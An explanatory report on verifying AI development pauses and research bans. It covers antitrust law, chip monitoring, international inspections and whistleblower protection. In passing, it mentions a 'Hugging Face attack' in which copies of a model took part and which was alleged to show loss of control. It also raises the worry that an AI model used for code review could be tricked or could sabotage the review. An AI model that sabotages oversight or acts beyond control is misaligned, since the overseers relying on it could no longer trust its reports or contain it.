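Anthropic's safety framework used to promise that the company would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 the company dropped that promise, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Pausing could have lost the company customers, revenue and staff at a critical time, and a less careful developer might have produced the same dangerous capability a few weeks later.

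By June, Anthropic was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It thought a pause by one company would only change who was in front. An open letter in 2023 had asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months, and none did.

Developers sometimes slow down a little on their own. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next model's main training until January 2027, and says it will wait longer if its security isn't ready. It will also try waiting 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it in research to make the next generation more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime. This fits the February policy quite well, since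 a company that is ahead can give up some of its lead.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Only the company knew the original date and will know when training starts, unless METR's staff can see it and are free to report it. The best public evidence so far is Anthropic's October filing for its share sale, which disclosed a delay of more than a month. Even this voluntary pause is more believable because a government can punish the company for misleading investors in that filing.

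Amodei (2026) thinks good behavior can also spread by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. Altman's quick promise to match the evaluators supports this theory, but the terms OpenAI eventually offered show that a competitor can copy the announcement more fully than the practice. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to the front to set an example also makes its competitors race faster.

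### When holding back is stable

A hypothetical example shows how much detection matters. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If one races while the other holds back, the racer gets 4 and the other gets 1. The numbers stand for everything a developer cares about, including safety. Without any checks, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

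Now suppose that they agree to hold back, and that an evaluator catches a cheat with probability *d*. When that happens, the other developer starts racing too and both get 2. A cheater's average result is

4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* = 4 − 2*d*.

An honest developer gets 3, so cheating brings no gain if the detection probability *d* is at least 0.5. If a state also imposes a penalty worth 2 on every detected cheat, a cheater who is caught ends up with 0. The average payoff from cheating falls to 4 − 4*d*, so the evaluators need a detection probability of only 0.25, half of what they needed without the penalty.

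The calculation assumes that:

- there are only two developers, with the same payoffs, and both know *d*;
- they care about average results and make the choice once;
- each expects the other to keep the agreement;
- the evaluator never accuses an honest developer;
- detection comes before the cheater has gained anything lasting.

The last assumption is the most fragile. If a developer gains enough before it is caught to end up with 3 instead of 2, cheating is worth 4 − *d* on average, and detection must be certain to remove the temptation. A six-week assessment that reports months later might therefore do little to stop cheating, even if it eventually finds all of it. False alarms matter less. If honest developers faced a 10% chance of a false alarm restarting the race, holding back would be worth 2.9, and *d* would have to be at least 0.55 to deter cheating.

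Developers could try to create the penalty themselves. Each might deposit a large sum with a third party and lose it if evaluators found a violation. But a developer accused of cheating would probably dispute the finding, and someone would have to go to court to collect the money. The written contract would also be useful evidence for anyone arguing that the agreement was illegal.

### Antitrust law

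Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including simple agreements to limit output. A pact not to train or release a model could look like such an agreement.

Felstead examines the problem using a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes after meeting a safety threshold. Letting each company decide for itself whether to pause carries little legal risk, but competitors may not follow. A formal agreement carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's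 failed test would still keep another's product off the market. The commitments, notifications and penalties that make a pause credible also help to prove that competitors agreed to it.

Courts might not accept safety as an antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in the agreement. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state attorneys general. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, but their lawyers might advise against such an agreement.

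Embedded evaluators avoid most of this trouble because a company can admit them without coordinating with a competitor. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that a court would view a promise to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together. In the example, developers can legally do a lot to raise the probability of detection, but the mutual promise to hold back might be illegal.

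The usual answer to antitrust concerns about safety cooperation is for the government to clear it in advance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on how competitors may work together, and they could use the inquiry to say they would weigh the merits of a safety pause. But federal guidance wouldn't bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits, and existing law on joint research gives only partial protection. A statute that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would work better, because developers who stopped to obey it wouldn't be conspiring.

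Critics on both left and right distrust such permission. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse," and *The American Conservative* expects Amodei's plan to create a cartel that favors Anthropic. Felstead supports only a narrow exemption with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. Antitrust officials would have to write those conditions, decide who could join and watch for any discussion of prices, so a scheme designed to avoid the state would need the state's approval and ongoing supervision.

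### Developers who don't join

A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it. If two developers slow down and a third does not, the third may overtake them, and the two will probably abandon the agreement. Amodei conceded in September that regulating every American frontier company was the most effective way to slow development, because regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate.

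Foreign developers are harder to include. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. A Chinese company might accept a visit from METR more readily than one from American officials, but METR is also American, and the Chinese government could forbid the visit. Anthropic or OpenAI could make a similar offer to a Chinese competitor, but neither could promise that the US government would let it share what it knew.

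Evaluators can watch a company train a model, but once the company publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy the model and train it further. The developer can't recall the copies, and evaluators can't monitor them all from one company's office.

A pause can still be useful. Its participants can use up some of their lead over outsiders, though they need to know how large that lead is. Amodei would also keep export controls on China, which would help preserve the lead, but only a government can impose them.

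### Evidence that nobody has to hand over

An evaluator with no legal powers needs the developer's cooperation to get answers to awkward questions. If OpenAI won't confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. In October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. A company that accepted these terms would find it harder to hide a problem, but it could still leave a document out of the files it supplied or let the agreement expire.

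A developer could promise in a contract to supply certain records, so that refusing would be a breach. But evaluators would have to go to court to enforce the promise, and a small nonprofit might hesitate to sue a company it hoped to examine again the next year. California's attorney general has less reason to hesitate. The state sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to produce documents and witnesses.

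On November 30, eleven weeks after proposing his voluntary first step, Amodei asked for legislation that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Some politicians wanted more. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

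## What verification requires of states

The law that Amodei asked for in November would put evaluators inside American developers whether or not the companies wanted them. It would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which might suspect the Pentagon of training its own model at a site no evaluator had visited. An agreement between countries has to deal with governments in three roles:

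- as inspectors, through their own officials or staff they lend to an international body;
- as enforcers, who pass the laws that let inspectors in and punish people who break the rules;
- as suspected violators, who may be running the forbidden project themselves.

One government can play all three roles at once. A scheme that relies on a government to enforce a ban will fail if that government is breaking the ban, so the designers have to decide which governments to trust in which roles.

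Published verification designs differ in the roles they give states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments play a major role in AI development and that the likely cheaters are well-resourced states. They suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leave the roles open. A "Prover" has to show a "Verifier" that it is following the rules. The Prover can be a company or a government, and the Verifier can be a government body or a third party. The US government could therefore be the Verifier when it inspects OpenAI and the Prover when Chinese inspectors check its compliance.

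### Who might break a research ban

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the four scenarios for AI's future, has studied the hardest version of the problem. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check an agreement that bans some AI research as well as large training runs. He calls the banned work restricted research and doesn't try to say what it should include. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

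- A covert state project. It is very good at security and may have secret data centers, and inspectors may not know that it exists.
- A known developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. It is very good at AI research and generally obeys the law.
- Academics and small groups with few resources. They may act out of conviction, and would probably make slow progress unless they found a completely new approach.

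Inspectors' main task with a known developer is to get it to show them enough for verification, but before they can inspect a covert state project or a small group, they have to find out that it exists.

Scher thinks tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI research, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. His informal guess is that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because investors and most researchers would stop. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 5% would stretch one year's progress over 20 years, so even imperfect verification could delay progress considerably.

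The threat of prison is less likely to deter staff on a covert state project, because their government would protect them. It would also matter less if AI systems came to do most of the research, since it does not deter them. Scher sees one advantage in automation, because monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

### Eight chips for four days

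Governments would like to verify a ban by monitoring chips, which are easier to count than ideas. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Scher's colleague Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the first and longest stage of training two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He used the original papers to estimate how much computing it took to develop each innovation.

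About half would have been possible with eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centers. A limit of about 10²¹ operations, close to what it took to train OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, but chips rarely reach full speed in practice. If eight of them run at 40% of it, then 10²¹ operations take

10²¹ ÷ (0.4 × 8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 312,500 seconds,

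or a little under four days. Outside estimates put the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500,000 times as many. Executive Order 14110 made most developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, so the four-day project would have been 100,000 times too small to report.

This is why monitoring large clusters reveals training much better than research. Suppose inspectors measure the activity of a data center with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would occupy every chip for almost five months. The four-day project needs about 700 chip-hours, a thousandth of 1% of the 72 million available in a month. When Meta trained Llama 3, its throughput varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, according to Baker and colleagues. If their measurements had an error of that size, inspectors would easily detect the training run but not the research.

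A large training run is one long job, while research consists of many short jobs that may resemble permitted work. Scher thinks software could use signs such as power consumption to help tell training from inference (running a finished model). But most realistic definitions of restricted research would be much harder to translate into signals a meter can detect.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably spot only data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for around 10,000 H100s. They compare eight proposed agreements and conclude that finding hidden computing power is the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of computing power needed for a violation shrinks.

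They are more optimistic about verifying the use of new chips and of chips that governments already know about. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data center is doing, they can have its power cut. New chips come from very few companies. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a registered building.

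Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power research needs, because he counted the experiments in published papers and left out failed attempts and most later tests at a larger scale. The amount of hardware used to develop innovations has also roughly doubled every year, and if the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a bigger cluster. However, Barnett expects researchers to use computing power more efficiently if governments limit their chips. Hardware monitoring may therefore miss the start of a line of research, but it has a better chance of detecting when someone uses the result in a frontier model.

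### Which powers the checks need

Scher lists 28 mechanisms and groups them by target. Eight deal with covert projects and twelve with declared organizations, which have registered because their normal work is close to the banned kind. Five check what known chips are doing, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading.

The table sorts the verification mechanisms by the power each one needs, using a new classification that isn't Scher's. A mechanism needs sovereign power if it depends on something that only governments can do or authorize, such as searching a building against the owner's wishes. It needs a legal duty if it is of little use unless reluctant companies take part. A contract is enough if the mechanism reveals something useful about a single developer that agrees to it.

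| Power needed | Mechanisms | Scher's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign power (7) | Intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets; intelligence gathering to find unknown ones; interviews with researchers and officials; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | 7 for covert projects |
| Legal duty on developers and suppliers (13) | Whistleblower programs; monitoring software on work devices; secure workplaces; monitoring of chip design tools; monitoring of chip factories; registration of research plans; review before publication; review of training methods; review of training data; monitoring of chip activity; limits on which models chips may run; limits on developing models that can do AI research; limits on spreading such models | 1 for covert projects, 6 for declared organizations, 4 for chip use, 2 for non-proliferation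 |
| Contract alone (8) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; signed statements by several employees; researcher education; records disclosed on request; tests for unexplained gains in capability; monitoring of what people use models for; secrecy about methods and data | 6 for declared organizations, 1 for chip use, 1 for non-proliferation |

All seven mechanisms that need sovereign power are meant for covert projects, and no mechanism for covert projects works by contract alone, because nobody can sign a contract with an undeclared project. Private evaluators like METR can therefore do a lot to check known developers but almost nothing to find a hidden government project.

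Some placements are debatable. A charity could run a whistleblower hotline, but forbidding retaliation takes a law, and only a government can grant asylum. Monitoring what people use models for can be arranged by contract, since many companies already do it to catch misuse. But Scher points out that it would give high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster, which would take a law.

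### How three of them would work

An international search depends on the host government's cooperation throughout. In the version Scher sketches, the host country would accept an international judge in advance, and investigators would have to persuade that judge that a site was suspicious. If the judge approved the search, the host government would still have to let the inspectors in. They would arrive at short notice and examine the building, files and computers. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so there would often be evidence to find. The judge would protect the host from searches without good reason, and the short notice would make it harder for a friendly official to warn the people under suspicion.

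To review training methods, states would have to legally require anyone who wanted to train a model on a large monitored cluster to submit the code. Software would compare the methods in it with those already known when the ban began, and a human inspector could examine anything that looked new and relevant. Scher considers the review especially valuable because a secret project's discoveries would be most useful on the largest clusters, where reviewers could recognize them. The review can't cover unmonitored chips. It would also need a reliable list of the old methods, so developers, who keep many of theirs secret, would have to reveal them to the reviewers at the start.

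AI-assisted code review can begin with a contract in which a developer agrees to let a model read its code, experiment logs and research documents. The model reports only whether it has found restricted research, so outsiders don't have to see trade secrets unless something needs a closer look. The evaluators must be able to confirm that the model reviewed all the code, that nobody tricked it, and that it isn't sabotaging the review. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a similar worry about sabotage when they relied on a model whose copies had taken part in the attack.

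### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at RAND, want a system that could catch a government determined to hide a violation. They limit it to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Inspectors would have to establish four things:

- that the declared work happened as described;
- that it was within the rules;
- that nobody used a known data center for anything undeclared;
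- that there were no hidden data centers.

One proposal has six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. Three of the layers use equipment. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips did, devices attached to the network could copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure the chips' power use. Inspectors would use the power measurements to estimate how much computing had taken place and see whether the declared work accounted for it. To check that the declarations were honest, inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on computers that both sides trusted.

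The other three layers, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies are the only layer that doesn't need the inspected government's cooperation, but other countries may find it hard to confirm an agency's claims.

Several layers of verification are safer than one. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. In practice, the chances aren't fully independent, because a government that frightens its scientists weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Extra layers also can't make up for a claim that is poorly checked. If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing misuse of a known data center but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the whole system would have about a 20% chance of catching a violator, because the violator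 would choose the hidden one.

The layers that rely on people could start soon, but those that rely on equipment need years of work. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network devices could be added to existing chips, but someone would have to make and install very large numbers of them.

Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspections as usable now, but they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. Governments that want verification before better devices are available will have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

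### Protecting whistleblowers from their own government

An employee who reports a private developer may lose her job. A scientist who reports a secret state project may go to prison, and her government may already be watching her home and her computer. Baker and colleagues point out that ordinary tools for private communication online weren't designed for someone in that position. Their solution depends on regular meetings in person:

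1. The inspectors set up an office near the workplace and guard it themselves.
2. The agreement obliges the inspected government to send relevant employees there from time to time, so a visit doesn't mark anyone as an informer.
3. Every visit lasts equally long, whether or not the employee has something to report.
4. Each employee reads what her employer has declared about her work, on a screen that representatives of both sides can't see.
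5. She can tell the inspectors in private if the declaration doesn't match what she knows.

An engineer who meets with inspectors can help them without knowing that the project is illegal. She might notice that her team had used twice as many chips as the declaration claimed. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, which would stop inspectors from using the meetings to collect trade secrets.

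Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, as well as money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that someone will report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 15 people, it would be 14%. Both figures overstate the chance for a project that picks people for their loyalty, and automation may shrink the staff of any AI project. Still, a data center also needs builders, guards and suppliers, some of whom may notice signs of a violation.

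A government might refuse to send its employees to the office at all. The agreement could treat the refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear inspectors may do with a country that won't cooperate.

### What nuclear and chemical inspections teach

Inspections limited to the sites a state declares can miss a secret weapons program. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Iraq's declared facilities every year and found almost no sign of the country's extensive secret weapons program, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts that this led the agency's members to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model for stronger inspections that countries can choose to accept.

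The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to some research on nuclear fuel even if it involves no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. This is a useful precedent for AI, where important research may not involve a large computing cluster. Inspectors usually have to give at least 24 hours' notice, but sometimes only two hours for a place on a nuclear site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). AI inspectors would probably want the shorter period, because computing leaves no traces like the particles that nuclear inspectors can collect.

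The inspected country has rights too. According to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from NNSA, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons, the IAEA must arrange limited access when a country asks for it, let the country respond to questions, and protect confidential information.

The United States accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol with a large exception. It can keep inspectors away from activities of "direct national security significance," according to the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* analysis, and American officials decide when to use this right. The exception makes some sense in a system that mainly checks whether countries without nuclear weapons are trying to build them. A similar exception would ruin an AI agreement between the United States and China, because it would cover any frontier project run by either military.

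The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it forbids all its members to have chemical weapons. A member that suspects another can request a challenge inspection, which only specially designated inspectors can carry out under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspected country can't refuse, but three quarters of the treaty's Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours if they consider the request frivolous or abusive. Scher notes that no country has ever requested one. Members may have settled their suspicions in other ways, or may have feared provoking a request against themselves. An AI agreement that relied on challenge inspections would need members willing to request them.

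International inspectors also need national law to enter private buildings. In Britain, the energy department, DESNZ, explains in its guidance that its powers come from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Britain declares certain chemical plants every year, and international inspectors inspect some of them. In the United States, under *22 USC 8122*, government representatives accompany nuclear inspectors, and the government can limit what the inspectors see. A similar law for AI could open OpenAI's offices to foreign inspectors, but the government would still control their access. Washington and Beijing had announced no such inspection rights by early December 2026, though they could negotiate them in their AI dialogue.

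### One scheme under three assumptions

Suppose an agreement bans research into better training methods and relies on four checks. Outside auditors work at known developers, reviewers read the training code at large data centers, whistleblowers have a protected channel, and inspectors can visit suspicious sites at short notice.

| Check | States are absent | States cooperate | A state runs its own project |
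|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors at developers | Only where a developer agrees | At every known developer | Inside the project only if the state allows it |
| Review of training code | Only where the owner of the data center agrees | At every known large data center | Not at sites the state keeps closed |
| Whistleblower channel | A hotline with little legal protection | Legal protection, rewards and asylum | Employees risk prison unless another state helps them |
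| Short-notice inspections | None without the owner's consent | At any site, with a warrant | The state can delay or refuse |

A verification scheme without state involvement could begin within months, as the evaluators at Anthropic did. However, it would not cover developers that chose not to join, and nobody could search a suspicious building.

If states cooperate, all four checks work and known developers have very little room to cheat. Small groups remain a problem because eight chips are so hard to detect, though a single group is unlikely to get far without a larger cluster. A government could also cooperate at every declared site while hiding a covert project elsewhere, as Iraq did with its nuclear weapons program.

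The scheme is weakest when a state runs its own project, because officials control access to the building, the staff and the evidence. They may still strictly enforce a ban on private research, since it would remove the project's domestic competitors. From abroad, the country could look like an exemplary member, with frequent inspections and large fines for its companies. Foreign intelligence agencies would be the main independent check, and they might have at most a suspicion that they can't prove in public.

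A government could make its own project easier to check if it prepared early. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the United States set up a verification project at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The project would adapt existing methods, such as inspections, and work with Nvidia under a defense contract to develop hardware that could monitor chips in real time. Other countries wouldn't trust devices that an American weapons laboratory had built in secret. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that all parties build the devices from the same published designs and take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions.

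The three columns can guide different parts of the same agreement. Contracts are enough to place the first auditors, and national laws can later extend auditing to developers that refuse it. Designers of the international checks should assume that any member government, including those that proposed the agreement, may be running a covert project. Such a scheme wouldn't collapse if one government withdrew its support, but it could verify a ban on state projects only if governments let foreign inspectors into their most secret sites.

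### Surveillance and abuse

A ban on research is more intrusive than a limit on large training runs. Baker and colleagues restrict their scope to activity involving thousands of chips, partly to limit government overreach. To find as few as eight chips, officials would have to inspect universities, small companies and perhaps private homes. The alternative is to monitor people, as many of Scher's mechanisms do. These include software that records what researchers do on their work devices, offices where personal phones are forbidden, and official review of papers before publication.

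Scher warns that bad actors could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. For example, a program that reads everyone's chatbot questions to find banned research could, with a small change, look for criticism of the president. Scher would have software do the reading and involve a human only when it finds something, which protects privacy as long as the people in charge don't change what the software looks for.

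False accusations would also be common. Suppose 20,000 researchers take a lie detector test and 20 of them have done restricted research. If the test catches 80% of the guilty and wrongly flags 10% of the innocent, it will flag 16 guilty people and 1,998 innocent ones. Fewer than 1% of the people flagged would have done restricted research. Scher thinks that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but in this example that would mean investigating about 2,000 innocent researchers. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend work on better lie detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

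One proposal includes several protections. An inspector with ambiguous evidence would first ask for an explanation and might then investigate one site or group more closely. Demands for more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips involved, or partial penalties would follow only if doubts remained. If the equipment can disable chips remotely, more than one party would have to approve doing so. Confidential computing, which lets inspectors run an agreed test without seeing the underlying data, would reduce the risk of theft.

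Most of these measures protect governments and companies from foreign inspectors. They do less for a researcher whose own government wants to watch her, because two governments that both want more surveillance could easily agree to it. She would need protection under national law, such as a court that can refuse a search and a right to see and challenge the evidence against her. A country without independent courts could sign the same agreement without providing these protections.

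The mechanisms also differ in how much harm they could do. Scher considers whistleblower programs minimally invasive, with little risk of being used for other purposes, and they need no new technology. Broad monitoring of chips and prompts carries much more risk and isn't ready for use between countries that distrust each other. Governments could therefore start with whistleblower programs and audits of known developers while they debated the rest. That would leave them with little protection against a covert project whose staff stayed loyal.
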